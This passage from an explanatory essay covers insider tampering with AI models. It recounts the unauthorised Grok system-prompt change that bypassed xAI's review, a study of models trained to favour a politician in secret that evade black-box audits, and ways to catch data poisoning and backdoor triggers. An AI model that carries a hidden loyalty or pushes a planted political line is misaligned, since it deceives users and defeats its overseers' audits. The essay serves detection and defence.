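An insider can alter a model's behaviour without touching its weights by changing the instructions it is given. Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Two days later, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

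xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, after the chatbot briefly censored certain sources. After the May incident, xAI promised extra checks on prompt changes and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts.

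Replaying Grok's training would have revealed nothing wrong, because the change was to its prompt. A serving system that refused any prompt without an approved hash would have blocked the change, unless the person who made it could also have altered the list of approved hashes or the program that checked prompts against it.

Publishing the prompt lets outsiders read it, but they can't tell whether the published version is the one in use. Hardware attestation, which Tinfoil's system uses for weights, could provide evidence that it is if it also covered the prompt. The company would have to apply the same protection to anything else that can change the answers, including content filters, search tools and the software that decides which model receives a question.

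The Grok change was easy to notice because it affected public conversations about unrelated topics. A prompt that favoured one company only when a customer asked about a particular purchase might have stayed in place much longer.

### How much a complete record helps

The best evidence that a record helps comes from Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). They trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to secretly favour a certain politician under particular conditions, and tried five ways of exposing the loyalty by prompting the finished models. None worked unless the auditor knew the politician's name. When the auditor knew the name but not the conditions, no method succeeded more than 17 per cent of the time.

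Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate samples of 100 training conversations for suspicious content. It identified poisoned conversations even when they made up about 3 per cent of the data, although at that level a larger share of the conversations it rated most suspicious were harmless.

The insider with 300 examples among 50,300 would be harder to catch, because the poison would make up only 0.6 per cent of the data. But if a company checked every example with a model that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones, reviewers would get 500 false alarms plus any of the 300 poisoned examples the model recognised, and they could read them all. At the same error rate, the pretraining data for one of the 13-billion-parameter models would produce about 1.5 million false alarms for 250 poisoned documents. The record therefore narrows the search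 much more in post-training than in pretraining. Reading the examples is also little use for finding traits hidden in lists of numbers.

A record can also help after someone notices a problem. If testers discover a trigger phrase in a model whose post-training data came from 16 sources, the company can repeat post-training with half of the sources and see whether the trigger still works. If only one source is poisoned, four such reruns will identify it, since each one halves the number of suspect sources. If the insider spread the poison across all 16, each half might contain too little to plant the backdoor, and both halves would then look clean.

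The names in the record are less conclusive. An intruder may have stolen the login to a named account, or an honest reviewer may have approved data that nobody could have recognised as poisoned. A name still gives investigators someone to question and a list of other approvals to recheck, but only if they can see the record. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that, after the Grok incident, xAI did not disclose who had made the change or how.
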